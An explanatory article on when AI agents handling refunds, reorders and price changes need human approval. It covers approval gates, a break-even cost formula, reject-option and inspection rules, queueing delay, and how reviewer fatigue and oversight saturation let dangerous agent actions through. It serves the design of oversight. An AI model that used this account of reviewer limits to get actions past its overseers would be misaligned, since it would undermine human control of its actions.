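# Human approval or full automation: when AI agents in business operations need a person's sign-off

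## What a human approval gate is, and the other ways to supervise an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, which are software connections that let it send a payment, place an order or edit a database. Many current agents run on a large language model, which reads a request, picks a tool and fills in the details, while automated pricing and ordering systems often use older statistical methods. Firms now use agents for routine work such as refunding customers, reordering stock and setting prices, and each firm must decide which actions an agent may complete alone and which need an employee's approval. A human approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. This is the most direct way to supervise an agent, but it is also one of the most laborious.

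### Three actions, from proposal to effect

A customer writes that a $60 blender arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent finds the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy and proposes a full refund. The payment system sends the money, which reaches the customer some days later. An employee could have capped refunds before the customer wrote in, could approve this one before the payment is sent, or could see it in next week's report. After the payment instruction goes out, an employee has very little chance to step in before the money is lost.

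The stock agent at the same shop projects that coffee filters will run out in nine days, and the supplier needs six days to deliver. The agent proposes an order for 500 boxes at $3 each, $1,500 in all. The supplier confirms the order, packs it the next day and ships it. Here a person has an extra chance to stop the order, because the shop can usually cancel until the goods leave the warehouse. After that, the shop has to take delivery and store, discount or return whatever it does not need.

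A pricing agent detects that a rival has cut the price of a kettle, and proposes lowering the shop's price from $40 to $34. Within minutes the website shows $34 and customers start to buy. A manager can restore the old price at any time as easily as it was changed, but the shop may have to honour the sales made in the meantime, depending on its terms and local law.

### Four arrangements, usually mixed

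OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes how an approval gate works. The developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of carrying out the call, and it saves the state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the run resumes from the saved state, however long the answer took. The software enforces the pause, so it does not depend on the model following instructions. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give the answer, so a pause does not prove that a person reviewed the call. From here on, "approval" means approval by a person.

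Under monitoring, a person watches actions as they run and can stop them, but does not have to approve each one. For example, a manager might watch a live list of price changes and use a stop button if needed. In after-the-fact review, an employee checks all or a sample of the completed actions, reverses mistakes where possible, and corrects the instructions that caused them. Under automation within limits, the agent acts without approval inside fixed bounds, such as refunds up to $50 or price changes of at most 10%.

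*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), which proposes an architecture for software built around agents, describes three ways to handle an action that would exceed a limit. The system can block the action, alter it to fit (an order for 5,000 boxes becomes an order for 500), or pause it for a human decision. The third option is escalation, which means passing a proposed action to a person because a rule requires it or the system is uncertain. An agent can therefore request review when a customer's message is ambiguous, even if the amount is well under the limit.

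Luo and Leon-Garcia's example, a company whose agent negotiates with suppliers, combines several of these arrangements. Routine reorders within set parameters go through without approval. When a supplier offers a multi-year exclusive contract, which exceeds the agent's authority, the system stops and sends the procurement director the proposal, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the stop. The director can approve, reject or modify the terms. The system also keeps a record for later review, and if the agent's negotiations keep approaching its limits over a quarter, the control software can lower the amount the agent may commit without approval.

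*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sets out simpler levels of approval. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and a financial transaction needs stricter approval, which may involve several people. AWS also permits standing approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a pattern of action once and matching actions then proceed without further review. A standing approval to buy up to 500 boxes of coffee filters from one supplier is in effect automation within limits, because the buyer uses judgement when writing the rule but nobody reviews the individual order. For that reason, AWS recommends that standing approvals be narrow and revocable, and advises against any that cover a whole type of operation.

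Writers use the phrase "human in the loop" for nearly all of the above. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to separate traditions that have since merged. In aviation the person in the loop prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises a grave act, and in machine learning the person's responses serve as training material. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds that in many systems with the label, a person makes the decisions with an AI's advice. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on programming agents, defines the terms more neatly. With a human in the loop, a person approves every consequential action before it runs. With a human on the loop, a person follows alerts or a dashboard and intervenes in exceptional cases. With a human out of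 the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. From here on, "human in the loop" means only an approval gate.

### Approving a proposal and overriding a decision

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the image of a loop with a test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the action cannot take effect without the person, that person is a gate. If the action takes effect by default and the person can only prevent or change it, that person is a switch. They apply the test to an older, influential scale of automation, which places a computer that acts if the human approves one level below a computer that gives the human a short time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between these two levels, and for a shop they seem right.

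Suppose the shop collects the night's price changes in a file for publication at six in the morning. If the file waits for the manager's sign-off, the shop has an approval gate. If the file goes live at six unless the manager objects, the shop has monitoring with a delay, and every price goes live if the manager oversleeps. The manager's screen could be identical in both cases. Monitoring, after-the-fact review and automation within limits all let the agent act without waiting for sign-off. They match fairly closely Baum and Laux's three kinds of correction, which take place during operation, afterwards and in advance, respectively.

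An override happens when a person replaces a system's decision with their own, as when a manager sees the agent's $34 and types in $38. Much of what researchers know from real firms about how people supervise automated prices, orders and loans is about overrides, but approval gates differ from overrides in at least two ways.

A manager with a right to override chooses which decisions to change, so the record shows human judgement only on the cases the manager noticed. An approver has to answer every request, including routine ones late in a long queue. An override also replaces the old number with a new one, so its result depends on how good the new number is, whereas a plain approver can only allow or stop the action. Store managers who set worse prices than the algorithm might still be good at spotting a price with a missing digit, and good overrides would not show that the same managers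 stay alert through a queue of requests. Many gates do let the reviewer edit the proposal, as the procurement director in Luo and Leon-Garcia's example can, and the evidence on overrides applies almost directly to those edits.

### How refunds, reorders and price changes differ

The table describes an ordinary retailer. Contracts, payment methods and the type of goods can change any entry.

| | Refund | Stock reorder | Price change |
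|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one loss | Small, usually no more than the customer paid | Moderate to large: unwanted stock, or lost sales if the order is too small | Small on each sale, multiplied by every sale until someone corrects the price |
| Reversibility | Poor: the shop must ask the customer for the money | Good until shipment, costly afterwards | Good for the price itself, poor for sales already made |
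| Speed | Money leaves soon after the instruction | Hours or days pass before shipment | Customers can buy within minutes |
| Number per day | Many, arriving one at a time | Fewer, often grouped by supplier | Up to thousands, often in one batch |
| Repetition of one fault | A misread policy affects every similar claim | A faulty forecast can distort orders for a whole category | A faulty formula can misprice the whole catalogue at once |

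Published advice on where to put gates emphasizes reversibility and money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It suggests human oversight for actions such as large refunds, order cancellations and payments, at least until the firm is confident in the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds other reasons to interrupt an agent, including low confidence about what the user wants and an action the agent has not taken before in that setting. It also lists purchases among the irreversible actions that always warrant approval.

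That rule is too blunt for stock reorders. A $1,500 order of filters that the buyer can cancel tomorrow morning is a smaller risk than $1,500 in refunds to strangers. An action can be reversed only for a limited time and at some cost, and the time limit largely determines which arrangement can work. A buyer who reviews the day's orders each afternoon, before the supplier packs them, can still cancel a bad one, so monitoring may achieve most of what a gate would for reorders. With refunds, the time limit has nearly passed before anyone could look. The shop has to act before payment or accept some losses, which may be reasonable because the typical refund is small.

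Price changes fit the published criteria worst. No money moves when the agent edits a price, and AWS's examples of higher-risk operations (financial transactions, data deletion, external communications) do not obviously include price changes. A firm that sorted actions by type alone might well treat one as a minor database edit. But if the agent lists the $40 kettle at $4 and the shop honours that price, the shop loses $36 of revenue on each sale, or $7,200 after 200 sales. The total loss depends on how long the wrong price stands and how many people find it, and a reviewer would see neither in the proposal.

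Repeated faults can be hard to spot when a reviewer sees one item at a time. If the agent has misread the refund policy in the customers' favour, 300 wrong refunds may each look sensible, and an employee who checks them one by one may approve them all. A colleague who later reads a sample of 50 side by side has a better chance of noticing the pattern. Batches of price changes pose the opposite problem, because one signature can cover 8,000 items, more than anyone will read. A gate on the batch is then useful mainly if the software flags unusual cases, such as any price that has fallen by more than half.

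### The reviewer's two errors and the three costs of review

A reviewer at a gate can approve a wrong action or reject a correct one, which is called a false block. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-block rate is the share of correct actions that the reviewer rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the reviewers are language models, uses the same measures under the names hit rate and false-alarm rate.

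The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose a shop's agent proposes 200 refunds in a day, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer stops 8 of the 10, a catch rate of 80%, and also rejects 19 of the 190 correct refunds, a false-block rate of 10%. Of the 27 refunds the reviewer rejects, 19, or about 70%, are correct. This share grows as the agent's mistakes become rarer, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

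The terms hit rate and false-alarm rate come from signal detection theory, which studies how people pick a signal out of noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The theory distinguishes between a reviewer's sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong actions from correct ones) and their criterion (how readily they reject when in doubt). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is about 2.1. A stricter reviewer with the same sensitivity might stop 9 of the 10 wrong refunds, but would then also reject 38 of the 190 correct ones, catching one more error and wrongly refusing 19 more customers. A catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer, since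 someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Review has three drawbacks that a firm has to weigh against the losses a gate prevents: false blocks, staff time and approval fatigue. A yes or no takes seconds, but reading the information needed to decide takes longer. AWS advises firms to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences, because review is a formality if they see only the proposed action. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate.

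The remaining drawback is delay, which affects the three actions differently. A customer who waits two days for $60 is annoyed. A price cut that waits two days may respond to a rival's offer that has already ended. The coffee filters had nine days of stock and a six-day delivery time, which left three days to spare. A request that arrives on Friday evening and waits until Tuesday uses up all three. Firms can set a time limit on approvals so that the agent doesn't wait indefinitely. AWS recommends sending unanswered requests to another reviewer or applying a safe default, typically a block. If the proposed order was correct, blocking it by default is also a false block, even though no reviewer judged the order to be wrong.

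## The cost calculation for reviewing one action

Human approval is worth requiring when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of staff time, delays and wrongly blocked actions. A business can check this for one type of action with seven estimates and some arithmetic.

If nobody reviews the agent's actions, mistakes cost the shop an average of p × L per action, where p is the probability that an action is wrong and L is the loss from a wrong action. L includes only what the shop cannot recover. If the supplier takes back a mistaken $1,500 order of coffee filters for a 20% fee, L is $300.

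If a person reviews every action, each one costs c in staff time and w in delay, whether it is right or wrong. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong actions, and the ones they miss cost the shop an average of p × (1 − d) × L. The reviewer also rejects a share f of the correct actions. Each of those false blocks costs B, which adds an average of (1 − p) × f × B. The average cost per action is therefore c + w + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × B.

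The gate pays when that total is smaller than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves:

**p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × B**

The left side is the loss that the gate prevents on an average action, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. The condition has two simplifications. It includes the cost of delay for wrong actions too, although delaying a wrong refund harms nobody. It also leaves out any further cost after an action is stopped. If the agent proposed too small a refund, someone still has to send the right amount, so the shop should count as L only the difference in cost between letting the mistake through and stopping it.

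### A refund example

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the refund is wrong | 2% |
| d | Catch rate | 50% |
| f | False-block rate | 1% |
| B | Loss from refusing a customer who was owed the money | $40 |
| c + w | Staff time and delay for one review | $2.50 |

The right side of the condition is $2.50 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $40, or about $2.89. The left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × L, or one cent for every dollar at risk. Review pays only when L exceeds about $289. For the $60 blender, review prevents 60 cents of loss on average and costs about $2.89. A shop that reviewed 200 such refunds a day would spend about $578 a day to prevent $120 in losses.

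The threshold depends heavily on the catch rate, which firms seldom know. In one experiment, people caught only 13.6% of an agent's bad actions. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold rises to about $1,063.

A higher catch rate does not always lower the threshold. A strict reviewer like the one described earlier catches 80% of wrong refunds but also blocks 10% of correct ones. False blocks then cost $3.92 per refund instead of 39 cents, and the threshold is about $401, higher than for the lenient reviewer, who misses half the errors. The strict reviewer is the better choice only when L is above about $588.

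Some of these inputs are much easier to get than others. A shop can get c from payroll. It can estimate f by having a second person recheck rejected refunds, and d by adding to the queue some refunds it knows are wrong. Any estimate of B is close to a guess, because B includes the future purchases lost when a customer leaves annoyed.

### Why a money limit is only a proxy

A shop that did this calculation might well require a person to approve every refund above $289. This rule is easy to write and check. It is correct if every refund is equally likely to be wrong and the amount is a fair measure of L, but real refunds differ in how likely they are to be wrong and in how well the amount measures L.

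A $400 refund for a parcel that the courier has recorded as lost has perhaps a 0.5% chance of being an error. Review would prevent 0.005 × 0.5 × $400 = $1.00 of loss and cost about $2.90. If an $80 refund has a 15% chance of error because the customer's photograph shows a different model from the one ordered, review would prevent $6.00 of loss and cost $2.84. Under the $289 limit, a person reviews the first refund and the second goes through without review, although only the second is worth reviewing. A limit that customers can guess may also attract dishonest claims just below it, since those claims aren't reviewed.

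Ranking refunds by p × L, the expected loss on each one, is better. With the reviewer in the example, a gate saves money when p × L is above roughly $5.80, whatever the refund amount. This is difficult to apply because the shop needs a value of p for each refund, not just an average for the whole queue.

### Chow's rule for declining to decide

Chow (1957) studied this problem in machines that read printed characters from documents such as cheques. Such a machine can name a character or decline to, leaving it for someone else to handle. Chow assigned a cost to each outcome and looked for the design with the lowest expected cost. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) gave the optimal rule for declining and the general relation between the share of errors and the share of cases declined.

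Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule that a machine should decline to answer whenever its probability of error is above a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of an error and a refusal. If a correct answer costs nothing, the average cost of answering is the probability of error times the cost of an error. Declining costs a fixed amount, so the machine should decline when answering would cost more on average.

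In the shop's terms, an error costs L and declining costs c + w, so under Chow's rule a refund goes to a person when p × L > c + w. This is the break-even condition for a reviewer who never makes a mistake (d = 100%, f = 0). In the refund example, the threshold is then $125 instead of $289. A firm that applies the rule without allowing for the reviewer's errors will therefore send too many actions to review.

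The fix is to count the reviewer's expected mistakes as part of the cost of declining, so this cost varies by case. Chow's rule allows a varying cost, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it that way, although *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers usually assume a constant one.

Chow's rule also has a consequence that the simple choice between gate and no gate leaves out. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, work through the case of two possible answers, with the cost of an error set at 1 and the cost of declining at 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80% and no if it is below 20%, and it declines only in between. A shop could likewise refuse very suspicious claims automatically. For a $60 refund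 with the values in the table, paying without review is cheapest when p is below about 9.5%, and refusing without review is cheapest when p is above about 53%. A person's time is worth its cost only between those two figures. (A shop may have other reasons to want a person involved before it turns a customer down.)

This calculation makes the strong assumption that the probabilities are accurate. An agent may attach a confidence figure to each proposal, but the figure is useful only if about 2% of the refunds marked as 2% likely to be wrong are wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. They prefer a method that sets the threshold from the system's measured rates of true and false positives. The probabilities can still be somewhat inaccurate, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold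 a case falls, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out. If the threshold for a $60 refund is 9.5%, the decision is the same whether p is 1% or 4%.

Unfamiliar cases are a harder problem. Hendrickx and colleagues and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) both distinguish ambiguous cases, where the available information does not settle the answer, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that many common models can flag ambiguous cases but cannot recognise novel ones, because they learn only how inputs relate to answers. If the shop starts selling gift subscriptions, the agent may report unfounded high confidence on the first refund claim for one. The first claims of a new kind should go to a person even if the agent's confidence is high.

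### Deming's rule of all or nothing

When nothing distinguishes one case from the next, the cases can't be ranked, and p is the average error rate. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming addressed this situation for the inspection of incoming parts in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that, under his rule, a factory should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below.

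One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to find and replace once it was inside a set, so the break-even share was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so the company lost nearly $0.30 on each circuit it tested, or almost $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store can check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting an error later costs $500. The break-even share is 0.05% and the actual share is 0.1%, so the store should check every transaction even though only one in a thousand contains an error.

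It may seem odd that checking half of the parts is never best. The reason is that each additional check changes the total cost by the same amount. If the first check saves money on average, so does the last, and if the first wastes money, they all do. The argument also holds for a reviewer who makes mistakes, provided that d and f stay the same however many actions that person reviews. (Tired reviewers break this condition.)

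SPC for Excel lists four assumptions: the factory deals with a single part; it tests the finished product before shipping it; a bad part always makes the product fail that test and a good part never does; and replacement parts are available. The supplier's process must also be stable, and the factory must keep inspecting enough to know that it is.

A refund agent meets these conditions poorly. No final test reveals a wrong refund, so the shop loses the money instead of paying for a repair. The more serious problem is that the error rate can jump when the shop rewrites its refund policy, when the language model's developer releases a new version, or when a holiday sale brings in kinds of claims the agent has rarely handled. Deming's rule may give the wrong answer if the rate has changed since the shop last measured it.

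### Comparing a person with an automatic check

Both rules compare review with doing nothing, but a business can usually have software do the checking instead. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Unlike Chow's rule, it assumes that people make mistakes too.

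Adapted to refunds, the criterion sets how much a person must add beyond a cheap automatic check. Suppose a rule that compares each claim with the delivery record catches 30% of wrong refunds, blocks 1% of correct ones and costs almost nothing to run. The reviewer in the example catches 50% and also blocks 1%. Replacing the rule with the person raises the catch rate by 20 points for $2.50 per refund, which pays only when L exceeds $625. If the shop keeps the rule and has the person review what it lets through, the threshold is about $407. This lower figure depends on the person and the rule missing different wrong refunds, but a forged delivery record could easily fool both.

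Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the costs and the prior probability as independent of who does the detecting. At an approval step, this is only partly true, because a human reviewer adds delay and wages that the software does not, and these must be added to the calculation separately. The method also assumes that someone has measured the error rates of both the person and the software. Firms often test the software but take the person's reliability for granted, which biases the comparison toward review.

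### What random checks can and cannot do

After-the-fact review of a random sample is the cheapest way to estimate the error rate p. If an employee checks n randomly chosen refunds, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At $2 of staff time per check, the review costs $600, and no customer has to wait. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

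The 3/n bound requires a random sample, independent errors, and a checker who recognises every error. If the checker notices only half of the errors, 300 clean checks show that p is below about 2%, not 1%, and if the checker notices 13.6% of them, the bound rises to about 7%. For the same reason, a long run of approvals at a gate is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would produce the same record.

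Sampling measures how often mistakes happen but doesn't prevent the loss from each one. If 1% of 10,000 refunds are wrong, a random sample of 300 contains about three of the 100 mistakes, and the money for all 100 has already gone. Deming objected to sampling in factories on similar grounds. According to Michel Baudin's Blog (2017), he considered it a waste of money that guaranteed that "some customers will get defective products." His criticism is fair when sampling is meant to stop errors, but sampling is still one of the best ways to find out whether checking every action before it goes through is worth the money.

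The amount of evidence the shop needs before removing a gate depends on L. The table below keeps the other values from the refund example and assumes a checker who misses nothing.

| Unrecoverable loss (L) | Gate pays if p is above | Clean checks needed to put p below that level |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 9.5% | About 30 |
| $289 | 2% | About 150 |
| $2,000 | 0.29% | About 1,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.029% | About 10,000 |
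| $2 million | 0.00029% | About 1 million |

A busy shop can collect 30 clean checks in a morning. But if the agent places a $20,000 order only twice a week, it would take nearly a century to collect 10,000 checks on those orders.

### A new agent with an unknown error rate

When a business first installs an agent, p is unknown. The usual advice is to require human approval for every action at first and to relax that requirement as evidence accumulates. Manufacturers treat suppliers this way. Michel Baudin's Blog describes inspecting every unit from a new or distrusted supplier until matters improve, and accepting shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection.

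The advice is sound for large losses but less clearly so for small ones. Suppose the shop thinks a new refund agent is either good, with 1% of its refunds wrong, or bad, with 30% wrong. Gating the first 100 refunds of $60 wastes about $260 if the agent is good and saves about $620 if it is bad. The gate therefore saves money on average only if the chance of a bad agent is above roughly 29%. This matches the earlier threshold, because a 29% chance of a bad agent gives an average error rate of 9.5%. A shop that thinks the chance is lower would do better to let the refunds through and check them the same afternoon. It would learn as much, and it could switch the agent off by evening. With $2,000 at stake on each action, even a 1% chance of a bad agent would justify the gate.

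Relaxing a gate also requires a rule for tightening it again. Brown and Rutemiller describe such a rule in MIL-STD-105D, a military standard for inspecting deliveries in lots. Inspection tightens when two of any five consecutive lots are rejected, and returns to normal after five consecutive lots are accepted. If tightened inspection lasts for ten consecutive lots, sampling has to stop. After ten accepted lots with few enough defects in total, the sample can be much smaller. Inspection can therefore tighten faster than it can relax, which suits agents well because an update can suddenly change their behaviour.

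Refunds arrive one at a time rather than in lots. For such flows, the telephone equipment manufacturer Western Electric recommended continuous sampling plans, which it used mainly on conveyors. A shop could similarly review every refund until 150 in a row are correct, then review one in ten at random, and return to reviewing all of them after an error. It should also restart the count after any change to the model or the refund policy, because the earlier checks tested the agent as it was before the change.

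### Rare but very large losses

The last row of the table shows where the formula stops being useful. Suppose a combination of errors could lead an agent to commit the shop to a $2 million purchase. If this happens once in 100,000 actions, a gate with a 50% catch rate costs $2.90 per action and prevents $10 of expected loss. If it happens once in a million, the gate prevents only $1 and costs more than it saves. No shop will have enough data to tell these two rates apart, so the result depends on a guess. The 50% catch rate is also doubtful, because a reviewer who sees one disaster in 100,000 requests has little reason to expect one.

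Expected value may be the wrong standard here. A certain loss of $20 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million have the same expected value, but the second is worse for a firm that $2 million would bankrupt. This is why firms buy insurance even though premiums exceed the expected loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

A hard limit avoids most of the difficulty. If the software refuses to place any order above $10,000 without a person's approval, no single unapproved order can lose more than that, and the limit adds no review work for smaller orders. A reviewer can spend an hour on each of the few orders above it, which should also raise the catch rate. A money limit sorted refunds badly, but it works well here because L differs by a factor of more than 30,000 between a $60 refund and a $2 million purchase, and differences in p are unlikely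 to offset that.

### One faulty rule and thousands of prices

The formula looks at one action at a time, and this misleads when a single fault affects many. Suppose the pricing agent adopts a new formula and uses it to set 8,000 prices overnight. There is a 2% chance that the formula is faulty, in which case the shop loses an average of $15 on each item before anyone corrects it. (These numbers are invented too.)

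For a single price, review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $15 = $0.15 and costs at least $2.50. A gate on every item would cost $20,000 to prevent an expected loss of $1,200, so under the formula, automation is the better choice. If the whole batch is treated as one action, L becomes $120,000 and one review covers every price. If an analyst needs $100 worth of time to examine the formula and some of its results, and wrongly holding back a good batch costs $2,000, the gate costs about $120 and prevents the same expected loss of $1,200.

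Checking one price can reveal something about the others, so reviewing a sample can be better than reviewing all the items or none. The calculation for single items and Deming's all-or-nothing result both fail here because they assume that each check reveals nothing about the next item. If the fault affects 10% of the prices, an analyst who looks at 30 random items has a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad price and can hold the whole batch. This prevents losses because the check comes before the prices go live. If the fault affects only 8 of the 8,000 items, the chance drops to 3%, and it makes more sense to sort the list by size of change and start with the largest. Sorting would miss a fault that takes 3% off every price, but comparing the catalogue's average price before and after would find it.

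The misread refund policy mentioned earlier is a fault of the same kind, and 300 wrong refunds of $60 would total $18,000. A manager can have the agent apply the policy to 20 past claims with known answers before it pays anyone, and repeat the test whenever the policy or the model changes. Checking the agent's use of the rule this way takes perhaps an hour and can save more than it costs, even when no individual refund is worth a reviewer's time.

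## Models of reviewers with limited time and attention

The break-even formula uses a fixed delay and catch rate, but both depend on how many other actions go to the same reviewer. Each request lengthens the wait for those behind it and may leave the reviewer less attentive to them. If a shop orders a hundred reviews, the queue can therefore cost more than the mistakes would have, even though each review looks worthwhile on its own.

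### Delay when a reviewer has little time to spare

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can decide μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. With a capacity of 20 an hour, or three minutes per review, the model gives these figures:

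| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 3 hours |

At 20 requests an hour or more, the queue grows without limit. Below that rate, delays come from bursts of requests, and a reviewer with only 5% of their time free needs hours to clear a burst.

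An extra request mostly delays other requests. At 18 requests an hour, nine on average (18 × 0.5 hours) are waiting or under review, and at 19 an hour there are nineteen. One more request an hour therefore adds ten hours of delay for every hour the queue runs. The extra request itself bears only one of those hours, so a business that counts only each request's own delay misses 90% of the added delay.

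An hour's delay hardly matters for a refund, or for an order of the coffee filters with three days to spare. But with no days to spare and a supplier that stops taking orders at four o'clock, a request that arrives at half past three and waits an hour leaves the shelf empty for a day. Delay does the most harm when a price is wrong. If the $40 kettle is mistakenly listed at $4 and ten people an hour buy it, waiting an hour for approval to correct it costs the shop $360. The shop could avoid this by letting the agent return any price to its last approved value without asking.

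The model underestimates delays for price changes, because they often arrive in batches. A reviewer with nothing else to do needs two hours to clear forty at once. When requests arrive at random, at 19 an hour, a second reviewer cuts the average time to a decision from an hour to about four minutes, although each reviewer is then idle more than half the time. At $2 of staff time per three-minute review, the second reviewer costs another $40 an hour, which is worth paying when price corrections are waiting but not when only refunds are.

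An automated system can send reviewers fewer requests when their queue is long. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social media platform where software keeps or removes each post and can also send it to a human reviewer. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to send. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the software sends a post only if the loss that a review would avoid exceeds the estimated delay for other posts. It estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge posts correctly, so the gain comes entirely from better use of reviewers' time. A shop could similarly raise its review threshold for refunds during a holiday sale and lower it on a quiet morning.

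### A reviewer who tires

A business can see its review queue growing, but it may not notice that a reviewer has stopped reading the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can check them, and warns that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect on safety and finds that sending more actions to a person for review can let more dangerous ones through.

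Turan's data are 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as ones to block, and counts the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the others go to a simulated reviewer. The chance that this reviewer stops a dangerous action is

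**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, stops 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and stops only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, whether the software or the reviewer missed them.

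| Capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula allows a rough check of the last column. With C = 25, the chance of a miss is zero for the first 25 reviews, rises from 2% to 80% over the next 40 (adding up to 16.4), and stays at 80% for the last 60 (adding up to 48). If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the sequence, the average is 64.4/125, or 52%. The same calculation gives 61% for a capacity of 10 and 36% for a capacity of 50. Turan's figures are somewhat higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions come late in the sequence, when the simulated reviewer is tired.

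If only 80 of the 125 actions go to the reviewer, the average chance of a miss falls from 52% to 36%, but every dangerous action among the other 45 gets through. Fewer dangerous actions get through overall if the software leaves no more than about 20 of the 83 among those 45. Choosing the 45 at random would leave about 30, so the software has to be better than chance at spotting danger, though it can still be quite poor.

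The result also depends on the reviewer checking actions in the order they arrive. If the reviewer started with the riskiest, adding mild-looking actions at the end could not weaken any earlier review, and the reviewer would still stop a fifth of the dangerous actions among those added. Under the same formula, full escalation would then be the safest policy, though expensive. A coding agent usually needs each answer before it can continue, so its requests are hard to sort by risk. A shop can easily sort a day's refunds or reorders, and should do so before deciding to review fewer of them.

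Turan measured how well the software scores the 125 actions, but simulated the reviewer and assumed everything about the reviewer's fatigue. Turan acknowledges that the peak below full escalation follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers, so Turan treats the amount of danger that gets through as a lower bound. The labels are also debatable, since three language-model personas labelled the same actions with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. The most permissive persona called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

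Turan excludes tasks such as detecting bank fraud, where a firm eventually learns the right answer, because the firm can then measure how well the person and the software each perform and use whichever is better. This exclusion seems too broad. Reviewers will still tire even if a shop later learns which refunds were wrong and can measure how quickly their accuracy drops.

The advice would change if reviewers' accuracy followed a different curve. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that people improve over their first few cases before they decline. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and eventually sinks towards 50%. Their software tracks the person's workload and learns when to hand over a case, within a set limit on human decisions. In tests on several sets of images, again with simulated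 people, it beat methods that assume constant human accuracy. On this curve, a reviewer who sees three requests a day never warms up, so a shop might do better to save requests for one session than to spread them out, if they can wait.

### Using past records to decide where an agent can act alone

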